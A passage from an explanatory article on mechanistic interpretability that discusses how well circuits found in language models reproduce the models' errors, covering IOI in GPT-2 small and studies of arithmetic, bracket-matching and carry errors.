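$$A_{\mathrm{ok}}=\Pr[\hat y_C=\hat y_M\mid \hat y_M=y],\qquad A_{\mathrm{err}}=\Pr[\hat y_C=\hat y_M\mid \hat y_M\neq y]$$

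On a task with more than two candidates, a circuit that makes a different mistake from the model gets no credit.

The IOI tests covered the manual circuit and three kinds of circuit found by algorithms. ACDC removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. All three algorithms were set up to match the model's full output probabilities, whether or not the model was right, so their objective did not favor correct answers.

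These are the results under mean ablation. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all prompts on which the circuit and the model agree, assuming an error rate of 0.88%.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
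| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |

The manual circuit agrees with the model on 98.8% of prompts but reproduces fewer than one in six of its errors. Reproducing all of them would raise overall agreement by only about 0.7 percentage points. The manual circuit also has slightly higher overall agreement than the EAP-IG circuit, which reproduces nearly three times as many errors. Even a rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts, more than any of the four circuits.

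Two of the circuits have a faithfulness above 1, which means they favor the right name more strongly than the model does. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) attributes similar results on other circuits to ablation, which can remove "distractor pathways" that weaken the right answer. Those pathways may also cause some of the full model's errors. The two circuits with scores above 1 have the lowest error agreement in the table.

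### Results on other tasks

The results were more varied on the docstring task, where the model is wrong 35% of the time. The manual circuit reproduced 77.1% of right answers and 35.8% of errors under mean ablation. But EAP-IG's circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and only 65.6% of right answers. With 14 candidate answers, a circuit would be very unlikely to match that many errors by chance. A circuit found by an existing method can therefore reproduce most of a model's errors, at least on a task where errors are common.

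Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits from EAP-IG on six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Five used multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, and one used subtraction. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its errors.

MIB's summary scores barely reflect this gap. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes the two usual scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from almost nothing to the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. If every circuit matched the model's average performance, CPR would be about 1 and CMD would be 0. For Gemma on the harder questions, CPR was 1.002 and CMD was 0.055.

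These scores measure average task performance, so they don't separate right answers from errors. They also give most of their weight to large circuits. In MIB, circuits with at least 20% of the model's connections contribute about 80% of the area, and circuits with 1% of the connections or less contribute under 1%.

### Possible reasons for the gap

A shortage of errors in the example prompts may contribute to the gap, but it can't fully explain it. The algorithms choose connections by running the model on these prompts. With IOI, the model erred on only about 1% of them (135 of 13,000), which may have given the algorithms too little information about how errors arise. But Gemma erred on 38.4% of the examples from the harder science questions, and the gap remained at most circuit sizes.

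A circuit may fail to reproduce errors because the search gave them too little weight. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC on IOI with errors counting for half of the score it optimizes. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Per 100,000 prompts, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors but about 7,600 fewer of its right answers. The result was similar when the examples were 500 different errors and 500 right answers, with error agreement of 44.2% and correct agreement of 91.4%.

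Some of this improvement may not involve the cause of the errors. Adding a constant to the wrong name's logit makes a circuit choose that name on more near ties, and the model gets some of those prompts wrong. When Zhang and colleagues took the replacement activity from prompts on which the model errs, error agreement on IOI rose. But adding a constant to the wrong name's logit reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as many right answers.

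A similar correction raised both kinds of agreement in one case, Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions. The correction adjusted the logit of each answer option by a fixed amount. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit had apparently lost some of the model's general preference for certain options. The correction makes up for that loss, but it doesn't show which part of the model the preference comes from.

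Errors tend to have margins close to zero, so a small difference between circuit and model can easily change the answer. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer whose margin was equally far from zero, to within 0.1 logits.

Comparing the errors with matched right answers made a large difference on some of the science questions. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections had a correct agreement of 80.0% overall but only 46.7% on the matched right answers. Its error agreement was 54.9%, so the gap between correct and error agreement disappeared. For Gemma on the easier questions, circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the connections still had gaps of 15 to 21 points. On subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors could be matched, too few for a clear result.

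On IOI, they matched 805 of the 884 errors, and most of the gap remained:

| Circuit, under mean ablation | Correct agreement after matching | Error agreement after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The circuits consistently move near ties toward the right name. If they differed from the model by random amounts, equally often in each direction, the two columns should be about the same. The manual circuit gives the wrong name on 5.1% of prompts where the model narrowly chooses the right one, and on 14.8% of prompts where the model narrowly chooses the wrong one. Its errors therefore predict which near ties the model gets wrong, but only weakly.

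The remaining possibility is that the circuits leave out components that contribute to the errors. Restoring attention heads that the manual circuit omits recovers most of the missing errors.

### How the result depends on the ablation method

A circuit's error agreement also depends on what replaces the activity outside it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that activity with activity from a single other prompt instead of an average, the manual IOI circuit's error agreement rose from 15.2% to 40.6%. But its correct agreement fell from 99.5% to 91.2%, and to 71.3% on near ties. Some of the extra matches may therefore be due to noise, which makes the circuit choose the wrong name more often overall.

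On docstring, the same change reduced the manual circuit's gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, almost entirely because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. So a small gap is a good sign only if both kinds of agreement are high.

They also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each missing component's output with a constant chosen to make the circuit match the model as closely as possible. This helped some docstring circuits, but the manual IOI circuit's error agreement fell to 10.0%. The exception on docstring also disappeared, with EAP-IG's circuit reproducing 89.9% of right answers but 60.0% of errors.

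Miller and colleagues had already shown that faithfulness is sensitive to such choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. For the IOI circuit, faithfulness changed when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, when they ablated every position in the sentence, and when they used more prompts to calculate the average activity. It also depended on whether they averaged the margins before or after dividing the circuit's margin by the model's.

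They argue that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. The IOI circuit only has to choose between the names under mean ablation, but under zero ablation it also has to predict that the next word should be a name.

Mean ablation preserves whatever every prompt in a template shares, so if an error comes from a shared feature, the circuit may reproduce the error without containing its cause. If the error depends on a particular word, mean ablation removes any information about that word that travels outside the circuit.

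### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Low error agreement would matter less if faithfulness still identified the best available circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of same-size circuits. They measured faithfulness on one set of prompts, using KL divergence. On another set, they measured how often each circuit matched the model's answer, right or wrong. For greater-than, they counted valid answers instead. They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the second set.

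On four tasks, including IOI and docstring, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on which algorithm found the circuits. A random score would misrank about half, so faithfulness was still useful. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness preferred was worse by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

The mistakes were larger when the missing activity was replaced with zeros. Among circuits made by editing a published greater-than circuit, faithfulness then misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

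Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model, and ablation changes that input. A circuit may then score well because it handles the artificial input well, even if it is a poorer match for what the model normally does.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough. They could try up to 50 sets per pair, so a useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

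The study's measure of behavior also doesn't separate right answers from errors. At an error rate of 0.88%, the model would get about one of the 100 IOI test prompts wrong. The study therefore shows that selecting circuits by faithfulness can give the wrong circuit, even when the standard is overall agreement with the model. It doesn't show whether this selection favors circuits that miss errors. Context distortion could still help explain the missing errors, because a circuit may contain the heads that produce a wrong answer but not the inputs that cause them to produce it.

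### Running the test

The recommendations and controls from these studies can be combined into a practical test:

1. Decide on the candidate answers and a rule for ties. Run the full model and separate the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Use the same split for every circuit.
2. Collect about 100 errors, which is enough to measure error agreement to within about 10 percentage points. For IOI this takes roughly 11,000 prompts, but the circuit needs to run only on the errors and a sample of the right answers.
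3. Report correct agreement and error agreement separately, along with the size of the circuit and the ablation method.
4. Compare errors with right answers that have equally small margins.
5. Repeat the test with circuits of several sizes and at least one other ablation method.
6. If a change to the circuit raises error agreement, check whether adding a constant to the wrong answer's logit would do as well for the same loss of right answers.
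7. If errors helped to choose the circuit, test it on new ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient. The full model reproduces all of its own errors, so a very large circuit can pass this test without making any of them easier to understand. A small circuit can also give the same wrong answer for a different reason, especially when there are only two candidate answers.

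A researcher with only one error can still run the circuit on the input that caused it. If the circuit gives the right answer under several ablation methods, it doesn't explain the error by itself. If it gives the same wrong answer as the model, the next step is to test it on the edits that changed the model's answer. Each edit should correct the circuit's answer if it corrected the model's, and leave it wrong otherwise. If the two respond differently, the circuit is probably making the mistake for another reason.

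## A worked case: why GPT-2 small sometimes names the wrong person

Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit reproduces only about one in seven of GPT-2 small's errors. Zhang and colleagues, who measured this, also searched for the heads missing from the circuit, then traced how those heads lead to the wrong name, including in the sentence about Sara and Courtney.

### What each part of the circuit does

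Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven groups, two of which share a row here:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Previous Token Heads | The word after the subject's first mention | Record which name came just before |
| 3 Duplicate Token Heads, 4 Induction Heads | The subject's second mention | Detect that the name has occurred before, and where |
| 4 S-Inhibition Heads | The end of the sentence | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
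| 3 Name Movers | The end | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | The end | Mostly take over if the Name Movers are ablated |
| 2 Negative Name Movers | The end | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The S-Inhibition Heads read what earlier heads wrote at the subject's second mention and use it to change the Name Movers' queries.

The inhibition signal carries both the name and the position that the Name Movers should avoid. To measure its effect, Wang and colleagues replaced it with signals from altered sentences. The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when the signal carried the wrong name, to −0.99 when it carried the wrong position, and to −3.16 when both were wrong. Changing this signal alone can therefore reverse the answer.

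The Negative Name Movers seem to work against the task, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that one of them is useful in ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit, which often prevents a pointless repetition. This behavior accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's output. In IOI, the head usually suppresses the right name, because the Name Movers are already predicting it. Such opposition may be common. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that seven of the ten later heads they could test oppose the Name Movers even when nothing is ablated.

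Because the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues tried to make the model fail by adding a sentence that repeated the right name too, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject. But an ordinary IOI sentence mentions the right name only once, so this doesn't explain why the model chose "Courtney".

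### Searching for the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues kept all 26 heads and looked for others to add. Each candidate was one head at one kind of position, such as the right name or the end of the sentence. With 144 heads and 25 kinds of position, there are 3,600 combinations, or 3,574 without the 26 already in the circuit. Adding a candidate means using the head's real activity at that position instead of the average over similar sentences that the published circuit uses.

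The search looked for the circuit $C$ with the highest score

$$J(C)=A_{\mathrm{err}}(C)-8\,\big[A_{\mathrm{ok}}(C_0)-A_{\mathrm{ok}}(C)-0.005\big]_+-\lambda P(C)$$

Here $C_0$ is the published circuit, $A_{\mathrm{err}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{ok}}$ are error agreement and correct agreement, and $P(C)$ is the average number of head outputs added per prompt. The bracket counts only when it is positive. A circuit can lose half a percentage point of correct agreement without lowering its score, but each further point lowers the score as much as losing eight points of error agreement. The searches used a $\lambda$ of 0.0005 or 0.002. At the higher value, an addition must reproduce about one more of the 463 errors in the training prompts to raise the score.

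There were 42,584 training prompts and 17,416 validation prompts, and no pair of names appeared in both sets. The search worked as follows:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much restoring each candidate would move the circuit's answers toward the model's. At this stage the errors as a group normally count as much as the right answers, although the right answers outnumber them about 90 to 1.
2. Restore the four most promising candidates singly and in pairs, then try the top 4, 8 and 16 together.
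3. Keep the combination with the highest $J$ on all the training prompts, and remove earlier additions that no longer help.
4. Repeat for up to 32 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues then used the validation prompts to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 90% of the best improvement and stayed within the half-point limit. After further pruning, 63 additions remained. The extended circuit is more than three times the size of the original, but includes only about 4% of the head and position combinations in a 15-token sentence. All the MLP layers stay active in both circuits.

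### Results on new prompts

GPT-2 small made 225 errors on the 26,000 new prompts in the final test. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, is the share of each circuit's wrong answers that the model also gives.

| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement | Wrong answers shared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14.2% | 99.34% | 16% |
| Published, with a bias toward the subject | 20.4% | 98.93% | 14% |
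| Published, with 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% | 38% |

The extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. It therefore agrees with the model on only 31 more prompts out of 26,000, which would barely change an overall score.

The second row is a control in which Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the subject's logit, chosen so that correct agreement fell by the same amount. The control reproduced only 14 more errors than the published circuit, so the additions must carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

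Random additions with the same structure gave error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Restoring arbitrary heads can therefore recover some errors, and at the median it achieves about a quarter of the improvement. The chosen additions still did much better than the best random set.

The additions may reduce correct agreement by more than the main test indicates. On a further 5,200 prompts, it fell by 0.85 percentage points, which exceeds the half-point limit. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing activity with activity from a single other prompt, the additions raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using averages, though it is smaller without them.

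### How the object can change the name

Zhang and colleagues then studied the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two mechanisms. The first, which they illustrate with the sentence about Sara and Courtney, involves the object.

In that sentence, "bone" comes after both mentions of Courtney. Attention heads can't attend to later tokens, so the object can't affect the output of earlier heads at either mention. But the added heads bring in information about the object that changes how the S-Inhibition Heads process the repeated name. This alters the inhibition signal, which changes the Name Movers' queries so that they attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

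To test the later part of this sequence, Zhang and colleagues used path patching, which changes the activity one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. They took the altered part of the inhibition signal from the extended circuit and sent it to the Name Movers in the published circuit. This made the published circuit give the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Its Name Movers could already make these mistakes, but the ablation had removed the information that causes them.

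To test the role of the object, they ran the same sentences with the object changed to "snack". They then ran the extended circuit on the original sentences, but replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from "snack". The heads' attention weights stayed the same, so only the information from the object changed. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

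When they repeated the substitution with the inhibition signal held at its original value, 68 of the 107 repairs disappeared, so in those cases the object affects the answer through inhibition. The substitution still worked in the other 39, so the object must also influence the answer by another route.

The 107 repairs alone are weaker evidence than they may seem, because "snack" is only one replacement and might also break answers the model narrowly gets right. The 68 lost repairs are more informative because they identify the route through which the change worked.

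### How a name can become harder to retrieve

The second mechanism affects the right name. An attention head finds a name by comparing its query with the key at the name's position. Wang and colleagues examined the Name Movers' queries but not their keys at the right name. They reasoned that because this name comes early in the sentence, its keys probably contain little task-specific information. The published circuit therefore includes no heads at that position.

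The extended circuit restores five first-layer heads there. Together with later MLP layers, these heads change how the model represents the name, and so change the key that the Name Movers use to find it. Zhang and colleagues copied only these keys into the published circuit, which then reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Copying the keys at either mention of the subject, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none.

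In their example, the right name is Katie and the wrong one is Vanessa. The changed key makes a Name Mover attend less to "Katie", which reduces the support for that name. It also makes a Negative Name Mover attend more to "Katie", which lowers the name's logit further. Both changes favor Vanessa, although the two kinds of head usually offset each other. McDougall and colleagues found that when the Name Movers are ablated, the Negative Name Movers have less to suppress and so make up for part of the loss.

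*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* provides separate evidence that early layers add information that later heads could use to find a name. The paper traces a "proper noun" feature in one sentence that GPT-2 small completes correctly. Five MLP layers and a first-layer head write this feature at the right name, and it also appears at the final "to". That first-layer head isn't one of the five heads that Zhang and colleagues identified, so the two results may involve different information.

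The model's errors also depend on the names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) covers all of the roughly 9 million sentences that fit the original templates in which the subject comes first. The model failed on 1.348% of them, including a large share of those with Lisa as the subject and Katie as the right name. Katie is also the right name in the example from Zhang and colleagues, so GPT-2 small may be unusually bad at retrieving it. But the model also did badly on several other right names when the subject was Lisa, and a weak key for the right name doesn't explain why it makes more errors with Lisa in particular.

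### How much of the error this explains

The published circuit reproduced 32 of the 225 errors in the test, the additions reproduced another 137, and 56 remain. Because 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, at least 18 errors can be reproduced by either change, so it would be wrong to sort every error into one group or the other.

The evidence is also less complete for some errors than for others. The altered inhibition signal is enough to reproduce 120 errors, or 53% of the total, but the experiments link the object to the wrong name through inhibition in only 68 cases, or 30%. Still, they identify information that the published circuit lacked, show where it enters, and show that supplying it produces the error, which is much more than a repair alone would show.

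In the sentence about Sara and Courtney, the model named the wrong person because information about the bone weakened its tendency to avoid the repeated name. Nobody knows which property of "bone" is responsible. It could be the word's meaning, the words that usually follow it, or something with no simple description. Until researchers identify the property, they can't use this mechanism to predict which untested objects will cause errors.

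As noted earlier, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that romantic objects such as "kiss" and "necklace" activate parts of GPT-2 small outside the published circuit. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that information about objects affects the answer through heads outside that circuit. But in the worst "kiss" and "necklace" examples the model itself gave the right name, so these examples don't show that romantic objects cause its errors.

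Another study shows that the object named in a prompt can suggest the wrong explanation for a failure. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of the word. But removing the feature reduced the number of right answers on those 45 prompts from three to two. In four other random sets of prompts, "the keys" still caused many failures, but the "cryptographic keys" feature was never again the one most strongly associated with failure.

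These failure rates aren't comparable with the ones above, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any next word other than the right name as a failure. The word "the" often follows "the keys to", so in many of the failures the model may have predicted "the" rather than the wrong person's name.

The two mechanisms come from one published circuit in one small model, and they may not carry over even to the next larger model in the same family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attend to the two names.

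## Why models that can do arithmetic and match brackets sometimes fail

The published IOI circuit reproduced few of GPT-2 small's mistakes until researchers added the heads it lacked. For arithmetic and bracket matching, researchers have proposed that the same parts of the model produce both right and wrong answers. In these accounts, many components each add a little support for some answers, and the model errs when a wrong answer gets the most total support.

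### Arithmetic from many rough rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". This model represents every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the answer in a single step, with no chance to write down any borrowing. According to their account, it does so as follows:

1. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the final position.
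2. From layer 16 of 32 onward, individual neurons in the MLP layers respond to numerical patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180.
3. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of answers that fit its pattern.
4. The right answer, 158, fits more of the patterns than any other number, so it ends up with the highest logit.

Other neurons respond to a remainder, to particular digits, or to two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

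Such rough rules can combine to pick out one number. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every answer from 150 to 180, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three rules, so its logit rises by 3, while the logits of 168 and 178 rise by 2.

If the third neuron responds weakly to this prompt and adds only 0.1, the model still answers 158, by 2.1 to 2. But if a neuron for multiples of 8 also responds when it shouldn't and adds 0.5 to 168, the model answers 168.

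In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model therefore uses these patterns but doesn't depend entirely on any one of them.

### What the wrong answers had in common

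The researchers found this circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly. Its faithfulness is 0.96, measured by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. The IOI circuit scored about as high but did not account for most of GPT-2 small's errors, so the arithmetic circuit's score is weak evidence about whether it produces Llama's errors. Llama3-8B gets 3% of additions wrong, 4% of subtractions, 8% of divisions and 16% of multiplications.

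Nikankin and colleagues examined errors separately, testing two possible explanations on 50 prompts that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, which counts against one of the explanations, that too few neurons apply to the prompts that fail.

The other possibility was that the relevant neurons gave the right answer too little support, either because some failed to respond or because they barely raised its logit. To test this, the researchers added up these neurons' contributions to the right answer's logit. The total was slightly lower, on average, for the prompts the model got wrong.

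A slight difference in averages explains very little about any one prompt. If the two averages differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, for example, there would be only about a 56% chance that a random prompt the model got wrong had a lower total than a random one it got right.

The total also leaves out support for the answer the model gave. In the invented example, support for 158 fell from 3 to 2.1, but the model failed only because support for 168 also rose. Most of these patterns fit many numbers, so the extra neurons that apply to the prompts the model got wrong may be raising support for rival answers. Adding up the support for the model's wrong answer on the same 50 prompts would test this.

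### The same numbers in another format

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested the account on failures more directly. It gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. Many of its errors therefore depend on how the prompt presents the numbers as well as on the numbers.

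They found that many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failing one. Copying the activity of roughly the top 50 neurons in each layer corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

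So the failing runs probably used the same neurons as the successful ones, but in a different state. The experiment doesn't show why the state differed. Naganna and colleagues copied activity from the later layers, at the position where the model produces its answer. In the successful run, those neurons were already producing the right answer, so copying their activity may just have carried that answer into the failing run. To find the cause, someone would have to trace what made the neurons respond differently to the other format.

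### Brackets and unreliable votes

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, could complete a line of Python such as "print(str(str(454" with the right number of closing brackets. The four possible answers are one, two, three and four closing brackets. Every model has a single token for each, so each prompt has one correct token.

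The researchers converted the output of each attention head and neuron at the last position into logits, as in direct logit attribution. They counted a head or neuron as right on a prompt if its logit for the correct bracket token was at least as high as its logits for the other three. They calculated each one's accuracy on 350 prompts for each number of brackets, and counted it as generalizing if it was at least 70% accurate for more than one number of brackets.

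They also measured which tokens each component promotes, counting a token as promoted if it gets at least half of the component's highest logit. A few components promoted the right token almost every time it was needed, but none promoted it only when it was needed. This can happen because a neuron always writes the same pattern of logits and can only strengthen, weaken or reverse it. For example, when one neuron in CodeLlama-7b supports four closing brackets, it also supports three.

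One head in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b was right on almost 100% of prompts for each of the four bracket counts, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison somewhat favors the head, which only had to rank four tokens, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. The prompts for each bracket count also differ only in a three-digit number, so they amount to four substantially different tests rather than hundreds. Because there were 1,024 heads to search, this head's high accuracy may be partly due to chance.

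Rai and colleagues conclude that models make these errors when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. Part of this is true by definition, since any error means that the contributions favoring the wrong token outweighed those favoring the right one. The substantive claim is that reliable components still favor the right token when the model fails. CodeLlama's results support this. It got 13% of the four-bracket prompts wrong, while the head got almost none wrong, so the head must have favored the right token in most of those failures.

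### Systematic failures and rarer ones

All seven models got at least 99% of the prompts right when they needed one or two closing brackets. With three or four, the results varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy, three brackets | Accuracy, four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
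| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

The GPT-2 models' failures on four brackets are systematic and can be predicted by counting the brackets. CodeLlama's 2% error rate on three brackets is much closer to the problem of rare errors. Its three-bracket prompts differ only in the number inside them, so something about the number must lead the model to the wrong token. The interference account doesn't identify what that is, which is the same gap left by the explanation of "bone" in the IOI error.

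To repair the errors, Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100%, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Amplifying 20 heads did little harm to general coding ability in the three models tested. CodeLlama's score on a standard coding benchmark fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, while Llama2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

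The same approach helped less with arithmetic. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, but Llama3-8B, which was already much more accurate, gained 0.1 to 6 percentage points on each of the four operations.

These repairs show that the models contain components that can produce the right answer, but a repair alone doesn't explain an error. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each fixed the four-bracket errors. GPT-2 Small's failure is also unexplained, because its heads seem about as reliable as those of GPT-2 Medium, which the method did repair.

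A more direct test of the account would use only the rarer errors. We could compare each component's contribution on CodeLlama's failing prompts with its contribution on similar prompts that succeed, then weaken the components whose contributions shifted toward the wrong token. If interference causes these errors, weakening those components should fix many of them without amplifying the reliable heads.

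### Computing a sum but missing an error in it

A model can also compute the right answer without using it to check its work. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether short solutions to word problems were valid. Some solutions had a wrong equation but the right final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Others had the same wrong number in both places. The table shows how often the models both rejected the wrong solution and accepted a matching correct one.

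| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models got every sum right when they had to complete these equations themselves. They had trouble checking solutions, which Bertolazzi and colleagues traced to "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers. These heads compare the digits in the equation with the digits in the final answer. If both numbers are 16, the solution passes.

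A probe could read the correct sum from the model's activity mainly in the higher layers, after this comparison. To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers took activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B and added it to layer 1. Accuracy on solutions with the same error in both places rose by about 81 percentage points. The equivalent change also greatly helped two of the other models but not Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which a probe could read much about the sum in the middle layers, and was also the best at catching repeated errors. This fits the explanation, although four models are too few to establish a pattern.

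The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the study explains why models miss errors but not why they make them. It suggests that a model's own check could miss a rare error once the model has copied the wrong sum into its final answer, because the two numbers then match. The experiments covered only sums of two single-digit numbers, so larger models that reason at length may check their work differently.

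### Additions that are close to a carry

Research on longer sums gives more detail about which calculations are at risk. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. Unlike Llama3-8B, this model writes one digit at a time from left to right, so it has to predict carries from columns it hasn't reached yet.

They define the carry potential at position $p$ as

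$$\Phi_p=\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. Rounding $\Phi_p$ down gives the correct carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with some random noise and then rounds the result down. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi_p$ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

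$$\Pr[\text{error}]=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The best fit to the model's errors had $\sigma\approx0.05$. With this much noise, a carry potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error, but the chance of one is about 2% at 1.90 and 34% at 1.98. The fitted curve accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors ($R^2=0.80$).

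Another experiment suggests that the carry is the main weakness. The researchers used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the model's activity, then combined them to calculate each digit. The calculated digit was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the probe's carry with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the probe's column sum with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%.

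Much larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Most errors were of two kinds. In some, the model shifted one number sideways before adding. In others, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. These columns have a carry potential close to 1 for the digit on their left, so the account by Wen and colleagues would predict errors there. Together, the two kinds accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

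The carrying errors seemed largely independent of one another. If so, a model with a 1% chance of error on each of 15 close carries gets all of them right 86% of the time. Bie and colleagues can therefore identify the risky columns but can't predict which one will fail.

The carrying account doesn't extend to multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, and it predicted the error rates worse than a constant would ($R^2=-1.74$). When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Small Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern. An explanation of arithmetic errors may therefore hold for only one operation or one family of models.

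### Which prompts will fail?

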